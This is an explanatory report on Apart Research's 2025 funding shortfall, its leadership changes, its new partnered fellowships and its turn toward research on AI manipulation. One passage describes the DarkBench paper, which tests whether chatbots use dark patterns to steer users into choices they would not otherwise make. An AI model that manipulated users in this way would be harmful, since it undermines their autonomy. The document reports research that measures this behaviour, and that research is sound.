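A donor who had given about $300 the previous December asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why Apart had no reserves and whether it had hired too quickly. Kran replied for Apart Research that the immediate cause of the shortfall was the Long-Term Future Fund's refusal of a grant. He wrote that Apart had been confident of getting the grant because it had done better than it promised under its last one from the fund. By his account, the application was the second-highest-rated of those its evaluator handled, but the fund was too short of money to make a grant of that size.

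Apart had few alternatives, as it relied mostly on that fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to cover its general costs. Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped, and Kran felt its reviewers had not looked closely enough at the applications or given Apart a chance to answer their doubts. Funders' slow replies also left Apart little time to react.

Kran conceded part of the donor's point about growth. Apart had assumed that its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and that donors would give more to AI safety as AI advanced. He thought it might have been better to stay at the mid-2024 size for longer. But he argued that the speed of AI development was a reason to grow, and that the budget had risen by no more than 50% in a year. Apart had raised only about $680,000 in the twelve months before the campaign. If its funders had given the same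 amount again, it would still have been about $275,000 short of the new budget.

If Kran is right about the Long-Term Future Fund, its refusal is weak evidence about the quality of Apart's programmes. Open Philanthropy's position is harder to interpret. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)* records that in January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a $161,280 grant for monthly hackathons. Open Philanthropy evidently valued the Sprints. It may have been less convinced by the Studio and the Fellowship, or Apart may have asked for hackathon money because it expected to get it.

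### Money for projects and money for people

Kran also explained that Apart could run out of money despite having plenty of sponsors because it lacked funding for field-building, the work of finding and training new researchers. It had enough restricted funding, which a donor ties to a particular research project. Many foundations and some companies offered such grants, but far fewer would pay for field-building. Kran observed that organisations with a single technical agenda raised money more easily.

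The Studio is especially hard to fund in this way. Its participants choose their own topics and most leave before the Fellowship, so donors cannot know in advance what research they will be funding. A donor who wants better tests for dangerous AI abilities can support a team that builds them, but a donor to the Studio has to trust its selection process.

In 2025, Kran rejected the option of moving to the topics that funders liked best, because Apart's theory of change depended on exploring neglected research areas. He also thought that people in AI safety gave too much weight to funders' lack of enthusiasm, and pointed out that many early investors had turned down Amazon and Airbnb. Those examples are a fair warning against treating a rejection as proof that a project is bad, but investors were also right to turn down a great many other companies.

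### More Sprint participants, few new places

Apart's own counts suggest that the Studio slowed down after the campaign:

| | Mid-2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint participants | 3,500+ | 5,000+ | 8,700+ |
| Studio participants | 40 | 45 | Not given |
| Fellows | 105 | 105 | 100+ |
| Staff | 8 budgeted | About 4 full-time | 8 listed |

The Studio gained only about five participants between mid-2025 and November. Apart's published number of fellows did not rise, but Apart may not have updated it, since its count of peer-reviewed papers also stayed at 22. The Sprints kept growing, and one event in November 2025, held with BlueDot Impact, had more than 1,000 participants and 15 local groups.

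Apart Research told donors that month that it was at capacity and could not support all the qualified applicants. It was finding more promising teams than before but had fewer people to help them. It could fit two or three times as many people into a hackathon at little extra cost, but Studio and Fellowship teams needed a project manager's time, so Apart asked for about $90,000 to hire another project manager.

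Some of this was deliberate. In a comment during the campaign, Apart Research announced plans for more frequent Sprints and quarterly research workshops, along with a staff reorganisation. Apart would probably have put more effort into the Sprints even if it had raised the full amount, but it is unlikely to have wanted so few people in the Studio.

### New leadership

Kran was already stepping back when the campaign began. He became chairman of the board and interim CEO, with the main task of finding a successor, while he built up the startup accelerator Seldon. By November 2025, Apart was calling him its previous CEO.

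His successor, Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, was a research engineer at Apart during the campaign and part of its leadership team with Hoelscher-Obermaier, who has since become a research adviser. Kran and Metz now sit on the board, as does Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

Of the six main team members Apart named in the campaign, only Raldúa Veuthey was still on the staff by October 2026. The Studio relied on research managers rather than outside experts, so this turnover may have affected it as much as the lack of money did.

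### Fellowships with partners

In December 2025 Apart announced the Partnered Fellowships. They last about 16 weeks, and an outside organisation or mentor sets the research agenda. Apart recruits the participants, manages the projects and supplies computing resources, so a partner can run a research programme "without building fellowships from scratch". The first pilot secured more than $70,000 in support for research teams.

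The Partnered Fellowships are what one would expect from an organisation that took Kran's point about funding seriously. A sponsor can choose the subject and knows what sort of research to expect, while Apart still trains new people. However, Apart does not say it started the programme for financial reasons, and there are other good explanations. Participants get an expert mentor, which Apart's own Fellowship often could not offer. Apart had also worked with partners such as METR on hackathons for years, so longer programmes with partners were a natural next step.

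The Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship of 2026, a joint project with the nonprofit Atlas Computing, is an example of this arrangement. It is about how to trust software written by AI. Formal methods let a programmer prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. The organisers argue that as AI makes code easier to produce, the difficult part becomes writing the specification and checking that it is right. If the specification for a drug pump limits the size of each dose but not the number of doses, a program could meet it and still give a patient an overdose.

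Mentors could propose projects in four areas. *Apply to Mentor Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship by May 5th* (2026) lists tools for extracting specifications from documents, people and old systems, and methods for checking that a specification is complete and correct. Other teams could generate several programs from one specification and compare them, or attack verification tools to find weaknesses.

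Mentors had only one week to apply, from 28 April, and projects were to begin on 15 June. Teams would present their progress in July or August, hand in their final work by September and show it at a demo day in September or October. An Apart project manager would run each team day to day. Apart also told prospective mentors that other organisations had used such programmes to try out potential hires.

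Participants needed eight hours a week but no specific background, and Apart Research extended their deadline to 31 May. They did not have to come through a Sprint. A hackathon on the same topics from 22 to 24 May gave applicants a chance to show what they could do, but the call for participants did not require it. Selection was based at least partly on an application form, unlike in Apart's own Fellowship.

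Partnered Fellowships have little need for the Studio's proposal stage, because the mentor proposes the project. If these fellowships take up more and more of the project managers' time, Apart will need the Studio less, whether or not it decides to close it.

Apart also offered a full-time, in-person version of its Fellowship. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey* describes a 2026 programme in San Francisco and Berlin in which researchers would spend six to eight weeks on projects related to security. Foresight, a past funder of Apart, lists the programme under AI for science and epistemics, which is also one of the possible project topics. This too fits the idea that Apart was designing programmes around what particular funders wanted to support, though working full-time for a few weeks may also just be a better way to do research than working evenings for several months.

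### Apart as a research organisation

By October 2026 Apart was presenting itself first as a research organisation. Its *About* page opens with research and evaluations on harmful manipulation by advanced AI, followed by the Sprints and Fellowships. Its Research Division defines the risks, builds tests for them, runs the tests on advanced models and publishes the results.

Apart's staff was back to eight people, the number in its 2025 budget, but they did different work. The 2025 budget had been mostly for people to support research by Apart's participants. Apart now listed Raldúa Veuthey, two research scientists, two evaluations engineers, an infrastructure engineer, one person to lead the Fellowship and one to coordinate the Sprints. The scientists had come from places such as the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Cambridge.

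This change also fits Kran's account, in which a research group with one main subject is easier to fund. But Apart had scientific reasons to choose manipulation. Its best-known paper, *DarkBench*, tests whether chatbots use dark patterns, design tricks that steer users into things they would not otherwise choose. The paper earned an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a distinction for the top 1.8% of accepted papers, and led the EU AI Office to invite Kran to help with tests for manipulation. Akash Kundu, the former fellow who had once joined a Sprint from India, was one of the paper's first authors and is now an evaluations engineer on Apart's team.

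Kran named dark patterns as a neglected topic in 2025, so the new focus does not plainly contradict what he said then. The programme has changed more in who does the research. Apart used to have newcomers explore many subjects at once, and now it also pays experienced people to study one of them.

Apart added another programme, Grand Challenges, in the autumn. When Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) advertised the November event, the site's menu listed Sprints and Fellowships as its programmes. By early December the menu also included Grand Challenges, which Apart describes as "research programs on hard open problems in AI safety".

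### Is the Studio still running?

Apart's fellowship page still described the Studio at the end of May 2026, but in October the About page did not mention it. This is weak evidence that the Studio had closed, because a shorter description of Apart could easily leave it out. Even in May, Apart counted only two programmes, the Apart Fellowship and the Partnered Fellowships. It treated the Studio as a step towards the Apart Fellowship and explained it further down the page, in answers to common questions.

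The December Sprint gives a slightly stronger hint that Apart may have returned to the direct route into the fellowship it used before late 2024. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) invites teams to spend the weekend of 11 December finding ways to distinguish AI agents that act on their own from those that a person is steering. Selected teams "continue through the Apart Fellowship", and winners get a fast track into it.

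But Apart also promises the winners "a pathway toward a publishable write-up", which is what the first stage of the Studio provided, and asks on the submission form whether the team is interested in publishing. Apart may therefore have folded the write-up stage into the Fellowship, perhaps without the weeks spent on a proposal. This seems a little more likely than a complete closure, since feedback on a draft is cheap and Apart still has to choose among far more teams than it can supervise. Apart will send selected teams the timeline with their invitations, which should show them how much work comes before a place in the Fellowship.
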